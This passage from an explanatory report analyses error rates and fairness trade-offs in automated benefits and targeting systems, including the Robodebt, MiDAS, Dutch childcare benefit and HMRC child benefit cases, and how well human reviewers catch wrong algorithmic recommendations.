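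Couples and people with an illness therefore fare worse than foreign nationals on the share of flags that are wrong. The ranking changes when the measure is how often the model flags honest people. It flagged honest foreign nationals at more than twice the rate of honest British nationals, and probably flagged honest people with an illness at less than half the rate of honest people without one.

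The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied, based on classified evidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain the disparity, because other characteristics can stand in for nationality. The department could not test for disparities by race, sex or disability because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about them.

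Couling has renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns an assessment under the new name. Couling argues that fraudsters pretend to belong to groups that receive more money, such as disabled people, so a model that finds impostors will seem to target the real members. This is a good reason not to infer bias from the number of flags alone, but honest members of the group are still wrongly flagged, even if fraudsters are the cause.

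### Why can't every group be treated equally?

Retraining may reduce these disparities, but it generally cannot remove all of them. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, with 200 incorrect claims in group A and 50 in group B. An agency might want both groups to have the same share of incorrect claims missed, the same share of flags that are wrong, and the same false positive rate.

Suppose it achieves the first two, so that in each group it misses half the incorrect claims and half its flags are wrong. In group A it finds 100 incorrect claims and wrongly flags 100 of the 800 correct ones, a false positive rate of 12.5%. In group B it finds 25 and wrongly flags 25 of 950, or 2.6%. Someone with a correct claim in group A is almost five times as likely to face a review as someone with a correct claim in group B. The agency can lower group A's rate to 2.6%, but one of the other two measures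 will then differ between the groups.

| What the agency makes equal | What becomes unequal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and reliability of flags | False positive rate | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| Misses and false positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 50% |
| False positive rate and reliability of flags | Share of incorrect claims missed | 90% | 50% |

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved the general result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the group's base rate, m the share of incorrect claims missed, and w the share of flags that are wrong. Out of N claims, the agency correctly flags pN(1 − m). For every correct flag there are w/(1 − w) wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives

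false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same w and m but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that makes no wrong flags. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar conclusion about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions, which are that a score means the same probability in every group, that actual positives have the same average score in every group, and that actual negatives do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

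Both works followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

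The mathematics does not determine which measure matters most. An agency worried about how it treats honest people might equalise false positive rates across groups, while one worried about wasted reviews might equalise the reliability of flags. The proof also takes the base rates as given, but in benefits they come from officials' decisions. If caseworkers refuse foreign applicants more readily because their papers are unfamiliar, some of the difference in "fraud" between foreign and other applicants comes from how officials treat them.

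### Rotterdam and the French family benefits fund

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to rank about 30,000 people on welfare, and investigated people with high scores. The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. By changing one characteristic at a time, the reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

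Rotterdam's model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, and the data did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The city had not chosen everyone it investigated at random, so a group that investigators had long distrusted could be overrepresented among the known offenders. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

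France's national family benefits fund, the CNAF, avoided one of these problems by training its model on several thousand randomly chosen claimants whom inspectors had visited. Since 2010 the fund has scored households and given the highest scorers priority for home inspections. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for versions used until 2018 and published its analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment and spending a large share of income on rent all raised the score.

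In France, the benefits fund itself decides how many wrong flags to tolerate, because it designed the score and chose to send inspectors to the people ranked highest. It also chose to predict overpayments rather than fraud. Overpayments are more common, so more of the flags count as correct, but many result from honest mistakes in complicated claims. Poorer people have more of these claims because their benefits depend on changing incomes. The model therefore concentrated inspections on the poor, even though it was trained on a random sample. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

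### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation before the city paid anything. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more incorrect applications. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and past benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Officials could see how each characteristic affected a score.

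The city measured whether wrong flags fell more heavily on some groups than on others. In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality and people with a non-Western background more often, even though nationality had been left out of its inputs. The developers then reweighted the training data so that the model learned more from some groups and less from others. In tests on past data, this almost eliminated the difference.

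In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications over roughly three months. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. One possible reason is that the developers had balanced a set of about 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people whom officials had already found suspicious. A correction based on that group may not suit new applicants, who were a different population. The model also sent more people for investigation than the city had hoped.

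A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from early on, arguing that the city should not treat applicants as suspects. Supporters answered that caseworkers are biased too, and that a model's biases are at least easier to measure. The pilot supported the point about measurement, since the city found the new bias within months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for welfare, had the error rates for each group before the model went into regular use. He ended the project in November 2023, after the city had spent about €500,000 on it.

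## How were mass errors in automated benefits decisions found and corrected?

Amsterdam discovered its model's bias during a pilot and ended the project. In Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain, officials acknowledged far larger errors only after automated systems had helped them stop or reclaim payments to thousands of people. The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, while the other three agencies compared databases and applied fixed rules.

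### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Entitlement depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the department used tax records of annual pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided a person's annual pay equally among the year's 26 fortnights, then compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation and demanded repayment from anyone who could not disprove the difference.

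Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Suppose also a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The scheme spreads her annual pay of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. With that income, she would have been overpaid by half of A$900, or A$450, each fortnight she claimed. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income for the months when she worked, but she was not on benefit then, so this does not reduce the false debt.

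The method works for people whose pay is steady all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million.

The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it set no limit on wrong debts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes one official's complaint in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without being tested with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A director shared her doubts but felt he had no time to act on them.

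A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023, and the court's judgment quotes its findings at length. The commission found that in late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefits policy, had also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed a paper noting that the law would have to change. Within two weeks, a draft cabinet submission said no legislation was needed and left out any mention of averaging. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It also described how his public drive for savings produced "a pervasive sense of pressure" among officials.

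Claimants warned about the Robodebt scheme, as did Community Legal Centres Australia, which represents free legal services, and by the end of 2016 public criticism was widespread. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report that did not question its legality. The Royal Commission found that this report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. A later minister, Stuart Robert, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", according to the commission, as quoted in the Goulburn Post. Robert says he worked hard to obtain legal advice and close the scheme. The scheme ended soon after the government's Solicitor-General advised against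 averaging in September 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning.

The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money. It also paid about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, before the Royal Commission had revealed what officials knew. In September 2025 it agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the agreement in June 2026. SBS, a public broadcaster, reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the compensation would average A$3,800 each before deductions. The court expects the last payments in July 2028.

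Few people faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officials at the other department while preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

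### MiDAS and the 93% figure

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had told the agency, and when it found one, it could issue a finding of fraud "without any human intervention", as Steve Gray, a claimants' lawyer who was later appointed to run the agency, told Michigan Public (2015). According to a federal appeals court, claimants received a questionnaire, and failing to answer within ten days could lead to an automatic fraud finding.

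The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. If the accused person did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. That increase was a good reason to check a sample of cases by hand, but the large review of the computer's decisions did not happen until 2016.

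The well-known 93% error rate comes from that review. The Associated Press (2017) explained that the rate covers just over 20,000 cases the computer decided alone, not all 53,633 fraud cases that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) says the system flagged. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower rate for cases that involved staff. The final count, in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017), covers people who had never appealed.

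| Cases reviewed | Who made the original decision | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000, reviewed in 2016 | Computer alone | 93% |
| 14,454, reviewed by May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| 40,195 without an appeal, reviewed by August 2017 | Computer alone | 85% |

If the 40,195 cases include the first 20,000, the agency reversed about 77% of the rest. All these figures give the share of flags that were wrong, meaning that the agency could not support the accusation of fraud. Some of these people had still been overpaid through an honest mistake.

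Michigan had also used averaging. The agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversed cases it had announced by May 2017. A person who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned wages for the whole quarter, as in Robodebt.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after complaints from claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit. Congressman Sander Levin then pressed for a review of past cases. In January 2017, the state reassigned the agency's director. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

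Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their money without due process. A lower court dismissed their proposed class action. In July 2022 the state's highest court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages for such a violation if state law offered no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were falsely accused, but the settlement covered only about 3,000.

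### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers much of their childcare costs. It pays in advance and settles the account later. A risk model, a severe repayment rule and the misuse of nationality all harmed parents, but in different ways.

From 2013, the risk model used machine learning to score new and changed applications. It was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* says these officials received no explanation of why the model had scored a case highly. A high score exposed a parent to an investigation but did not itself cost them any money. A parent with complete records could come through an investigation with little more than delay and worry.

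The recovery rule created the ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit is €10,000, and a mother can prove she paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule might cost her about €500, but the all-or-nothing rule would cost her €10,000. The rule applied whether a model, a tip-off or a group investigation had led officials to a parent's file. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld it for years before changing its position in October 2019.

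Nationality affected whom officials suspected. The risk model used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator, which the data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Officials also searched by nationality without the model. According to Amnesty, suspicions about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to look into about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants, more than 97% of whom were not among the original suspects. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

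Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. A parliamentary committee heard in 2020 that officials had assumed 80% of the parents in such groups were fraudulent and 20% were honest. By acting on this guess, they in effect accepted a 20% error rate, or 60 wrongful accusations in a group of 300 families, before reviewing any individual files.

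Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents at one agency in Eindhoven, began challenging the authority after it stopped their benefits in 2014. The National Ombudsman called for compensation in 2017. That year the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, also told her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. Two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pressing the government until it conceded.

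The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

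HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some do not tell HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these parents by matching its records with airline passenger data from the Home Office. The match produced a list of people who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

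HMRC knew that the travel data could mislead, because it included passengers who had cancelled their flights and left out people who came home by ferry or train. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked PAYE, the payroll tax system, for signs of continuing British employment before they contacted anyone. This check cleared 527 of 4,183 matched claimants. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

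In May 2025, staff at a workshop decided to move the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced investigators HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and HMRC thought the check was too difficult for temporary staff. A minister later told Parliament that HMRC had left out the check to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). Nobody assessed how many more families would wrongly lose their payments, and no senior official was responsible for the whole project. The matching period also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

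| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Families whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Families HMRC later accepted as eligible | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Share of suspensions that were wrong | 39% | 59% |

The National Audit Office gives 46% for the pilot instead of 39% because it includes families the PAYE check cleared before any suspension. The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown* reported a higher figure for the rollout, based on a count from November 2025, when many cases were still open.

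The missing check explains only part of the rise. When HMRC finally applied a simplified version of the check, it cleared 5,327 families. If HMRC had done so at the start, it would have suspended 18,467 payments, and 48% of those suspensions would still have been wrong. HMRC attributes the difference from the pilot to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

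HMRC had in effect accepted a large number of errors before it dropped the check. It planned to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year. At the pilot's success rate, that would have required about 33,300 suspensions, about 12,900 of them wrong. HMRC's equality assessment described the effect on eligible families as a small administrative burden for less than 1% of recipients. That percentage was right, since 14,156 families are only 0.2% of recipients, but most of the suspensions were mistakes.

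Large numbers of families called HMRC, and journalists and members of parliament took up their cases. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the data showed no return. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October, about three months after the rollout began. It apologised and restored the 5,327 payments by mid-November. By the end of December it had resolved 93% of the eligible families' cases. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63.

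HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks PAYE records first, uses ferry and train records, and gives families a month to reply before it suspends payments. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* notes that the PAYE check cannot clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up most of the cases.

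### The burden of proof as a hidden error tolerance

All four agencies treated a doubtful record as true unless the claimant disproved it. Agencies can fairly ask claimants for evidence, since claimants know where they live and what they earned, but that is very different from treating a failure to reply as confirmation of the record. Robodebt went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people could need payslips more than five years old. HMRC sent many parents a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, and ended payments to those who did not reply.

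The Australian department's internal legal advice seems to have gone further and assumed that anyone with a debt based on averaging must have failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty on top of the debt. The Royal Commission called that "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

This arrangement also distorts the error rate. Let w be the share of flags that are wrong, and r the share of wrongly flagged people who manage to prove it. The agency discovers only the errors that people prove, so

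recorded share of wrong flags = w × r,

while the errors that stand are w × (1 − r). Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 400 of them wrongly. If 90% of the 400 can prove their case, the agency records an error rate of 36%, and 40 people lose money they were entitled to. If it demands more documents and only half succeed, the recorded rate falls to 20%, but 200 people lose money. An agency can therefore improve its statistics by making its form harder to complete.

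The same effect may explain some of the difference between the British pilot and the rollout. Telephone confirmation probably let some ineligible people keep their benefit, as HMRC suggests, but it also let eligible people keep theirs when they could not have found their old travel tickets. The pilot's 39% may therefore be too low, because it counts eligible parents who did not reply as ineligible.

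A rule that treats silence as guilt works like a score threshold. In Michigan, the final review upheld about 15% of the fraud findings that the computer made alone and nobody appealed. Treating everyone in such a group as guilty makes sense under the cost rule only if a false accusation of fraud is less than a fifth as bad as a missed fraud. It is hard to believe anyone would have defended that ratio in public, given the fourfold penalty.

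### Would a published limit have stopped them sooner?

A published limit on errors would probably have helped most in Michigan and Britain. If reviewers in Michigan had checked 100 of the computer's decisions in the first months, they would almost certainly have found that most were wrong. Any reasonable limit would have stopped the system long before August 2015.

In Britain, HMRC had opened about 2,000 cases when it sharply increased the pace in mid-September 2025. If it had waited for the results of those cases and compared them with the pilot, it could have avoided more than 21,000 suspensions. At the overall error rate, about 13,000 of those suspensions were wrong.

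A maximum error rate would have worked for Robodebt only if someone outside the department had compared a sample of debts with real payslips. Officials hid the method from Cabinet and misled the Ombudsman, and a minister quoted accuracy figures he knew were wrong. They could also have misreported compliance with a limit, particularly if they counted every debt that nobody had disproved as correct. Even a low error rate would not have made the scheme lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which sets a maximum error rate. It did recommend that agencies document the assumptions behind their expected savings, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

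In the Netherlands, a limit on the model's wrong flags would not have changed the rule for recovering benefits. By the authority's standards, the model was correct to flag a parent with €500 in missing receipts, but under that rule she owed €10,000. Parents needed a limit on the size of the penalty as well as on the number of mistakes.

The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC state how much risk it is willing to accept in such projects, but did not propose a number. If HMRC had set a limit of 40%, both the pilot and the plan would have passed, and the plan would have suspended payments to about 12,900 eligible families in a year. HMRC could have protected those families by setting a much lower limit or by asking for evidence before suspending payments, as it has done since March 2026.

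## How many wrong recommendations do human reviewers catch?

Armies, police forces and benefits agencies all answer criticism of their software by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. How good an answer this is depends on the detection rate of reviewers, which is the share of false positives that they catch before anyone acts on them:

wrong actions = wrong flags × (1 − detection rate).

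The tool in the opening example wrongly flagged 990 people. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the agency still acts against 396.

The share of wrong flags that reviewers catch has to be weighed against the share of correct flags they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would reject half of the 990 wrong flags and half of the 900 correct ones, so 52% of the flags the agency acted on would still be wrong. If reviewers reject 60% of the wrong flags and only 10% of the correct ones, that figure falls to 33%.

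HMRC's child benefit pilot is one of the few real cases in which an outsider can calculate the share of wrong flags caught. The payroll check cleared 527 eligible families but missed another 1,411, so it caught 27%.

### Choosing a face from a list

Most of the available measurements come from face matching, where experimenters know who is in each picture. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real passport photographs and an earlier version of the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody pictures. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million Australian passport holders. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

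Passport officers who used such software in their daily work got 48% of the lists right, the same as untrained people. Years in the job made no difference. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an agency could probably gain more by testing its reviewers and choosing the best than by relying on experience.

These scores count both failing to find the right person and choosing the wrong one. Newer experiments report separate results for lists that omit the right person, where picking any face means accepting a false positive. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in the list. When it was missing, they wrongly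 picked someone 28% of the time if the screen showed the candidates in a grid and about 40% if it showed them singly or in columns of four, so whoever designs the screen also affects how many errors get through.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 American adults complete two tasks, each comparing a picture of a criminal with three candidates, all presumably innocent. 74% of participants picked someone when each candidate came with a software score, and 57% did when each came with a short biography.

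Stewart and Kukucka had assigned the scores and biographies at random. A high score made a face seem more similar but did not change whom people picked, whereas the biographies did. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, when a third would have done so by chance. The volunteers were not very attentive, since only 14% made fewer than two mistakes in a simple check of what they had seen. On the other hand, a police database of millions would return closer lookalikes than the study used.

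Comparing one photograph with one person is easier, but *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers still accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. The table applies these results to the 990 wrong flags as a guide to the range, not a forecast for any agency.

| Reviewers and task | Detection rate | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passport officers, one photograph and a live person | 86% | 139 |
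| Untrained people, 50 faces in a grid | 72% | 277 |
| Untrained people, 50 faces in columns of four | 59% | 406 |
| Untrained people, three faces with biographies | 43% | 564 |
| Untrained people, three faces with software scores | 26% | 733 |

### When the software is usually right

Reviewers often work with software that is more accurate than they are. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, told 129 people truthfully that a simulated system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw the system's answer and gave their final one. The advice made them more accurate on average, but they still did worse than the system would have done alone. When the system was wrong, its advice made them less accurate. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm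 teams* (2024) describes the same pattern in earlier work, in which people overturned correct answers and missed real errors.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. As software improves, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, which would offset part of the improvement. Suppose 500 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch 75% of them, leaving 125. If better software reduces the wrong flags to 100 and reviewers then catch only half, 50 remain. The software makes 80% fewer errors, but wrong actions fall by only 60%. Lavender's selections were reportedly wrong about one time in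 ten, which is about the mismatch rate at which people in the experiment missed nearly half the mismatches.

Real errors may be harder to catch than those in many experiments. Mueller and colleagues point out that people tend to have difficulty with the same pairs of faces as the software, so a test in which researchers simulate the software's mistakes at random probably overstates how well reviewers catch real ones.

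Reviewers' beliefs about a system's accuracy also affect how well they handle its errors. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 94 participants, nearly all in Germany, advice from a system that was right about 93% of the time. They told participants it was 95% accurate in one round and 70% accurate in another. Participants handled the system's errors better when they thought it was 70% accurate, but did slightly worse when it was right. A vendor that exaggerates its product's accuracy may therefore weaken the human check on it.

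### Cadets and civil servants

There is less military evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people easier to sway. But these figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't measure how often people catch wrong advice.

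Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of cases, while the public did so in 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies.

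The cadets did not necessarily catch 92% of the errors, because the analysis, judging by its number of cases, seems to have included people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, little better than guessing. If both groups did as well in the main rounds, which is optimistic because those had time limits, the cadets would have reached the right answer in about 69% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the public in about 34%. Better aircraft recognition would account for 25 points of that 35-point gap, and resistance to bad advice for only ten. Even sceptical reviewers will therefore miss many errors if they cannot do the task themselves.

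In 2022, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on decisions in benefits and other public services, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. The civil servants in the third did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary. The results slightly ease the concern that people trust computers blindly, but the experiments did not measure how many wrong recommendations officials would catch.

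### Why reviewers miss errors

Missed errors are usually blamed on lack of time, which matters more in some tasks than in others. People comparing two faces usually decide within five or six seconds, because everything they need is on the screen. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy even when participants had ten seconds to look. Someone checking whether a man is a militant, or whether a family still lives in Britain, needs information that isn't on the screen. The 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer described were long enough to read a recommendation but too short to check it.

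More time also helps little if reviewers have only the data the software used. If a database lists a school as a military building, an analyst who rereads the entry will probably agree with it. HMRC's payroll check caught errors because it used records that were not in the travel data.

None of these experiments gave reviewers a quota, so the effect of quotas has to be inferred. Wolf notes that the same number of operators will process fewer targets if they get more time for each. A team of ten working a 35-hour week has 42 minutes for each flag if it must review 500, but about ten minutes if managers demand 2,000. Managers who count strikes or matches also give their staff a reason not to look for errors, because each rejected flag reduces the total.

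### What would help them?

Reviewers are more independent if they form a view before they see the software's. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and shuffling the candidates, because in an earlier experiment fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print researchers had put at the top of the list. Alternatively, the system could reveal the score only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and log any change to show how often the score, rather than the face, determined the final decision.

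A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, and either can reject a flag, 158 of the 990 wrong flags remain instead of the 396 left by one reviewer. But if each also rejects 10% of the 900 correct flags, the agency keeps only 729. The real gain would be smaller because both reviewers will find some of the same cases hard, and it disappears if the second defers to the first. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that the second reviewer should not know the first one's decision. They cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

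An agency can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. White, Dunn and colleagues proposed slipping known matches into passport officers' lists, and Stewart and Kukucka propose adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. Planting also makes errors more common. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, adding 125 planted errors doubles the share of wrong flags from 10% to 20%. An army would have to do this in exercises or ensure that no planted file could lead to a strike.

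Without such tests, override records are hard to interpret. If reviewers reject one flag in ten, they may be catching every error or discarding only correct flags.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that training, better design and better procedures can all reduce overreliance. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but cadets differ from the public in other ways, including how many study science and engineering.

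### Should the balance be fixed in advance?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that armies are putting human judgement in the wrong place, because a last-minute override is the least reliable way to correct a targeting system. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers in a combat zone see one that could belong to a fighter or a plumber. They can look at how it moves, when it appears and whether it is near a known threat. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

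Somebody has to decide how many missed threats to accept to avoid one attack on an innocent driver. Santoro wants commanders and political leaders to settle this beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that the answer does not depend on how nervous each operator is. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unexpected change in the pattern of attacks. Engineers, purchasers and commanders would share responsibility, and the consequences for each would depend on whether they had made an honest mistake, been negligent or knowingly done wrong.

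Critics argue that combat is too novel for a model trained on past data. Santoro answers that if a situation is too strange for a model with extensive operational data, there is little reason to expect one exhausted person to handle it better. He thinks novelty strengthens the case for rules made in advance, since intuition is most likely to fail in ambiguous situations.

He is right about the balance of errors, because the person who sets the threshold can control how many innocent drivers the army attacks in a year and an operator who sees one van at a time cannot. His answer on novelty is weaker. Even a soldier who cannot classify the van better than the model can notice that something is odd and wait or ask for another look. The Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence would not have signalled a need to wait. Engineers can build software that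 declines to answer in unfamiliar conditions, but the software must be able to detect those conditions.

Another argument for individual judgement is that some facts are available only to the person on the spot. A soldier may see children climb out of the van, which nobody could have written into a rule in advance. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, so someone has to be able to stop it. Santoro's argument mainly concerns an operator who has no more information than the system, and it is much less convincing when the operator has more. Wolf takes a middle position, arguing that human oversight remains essential but that armies can also take precautions elsewhere in the process.

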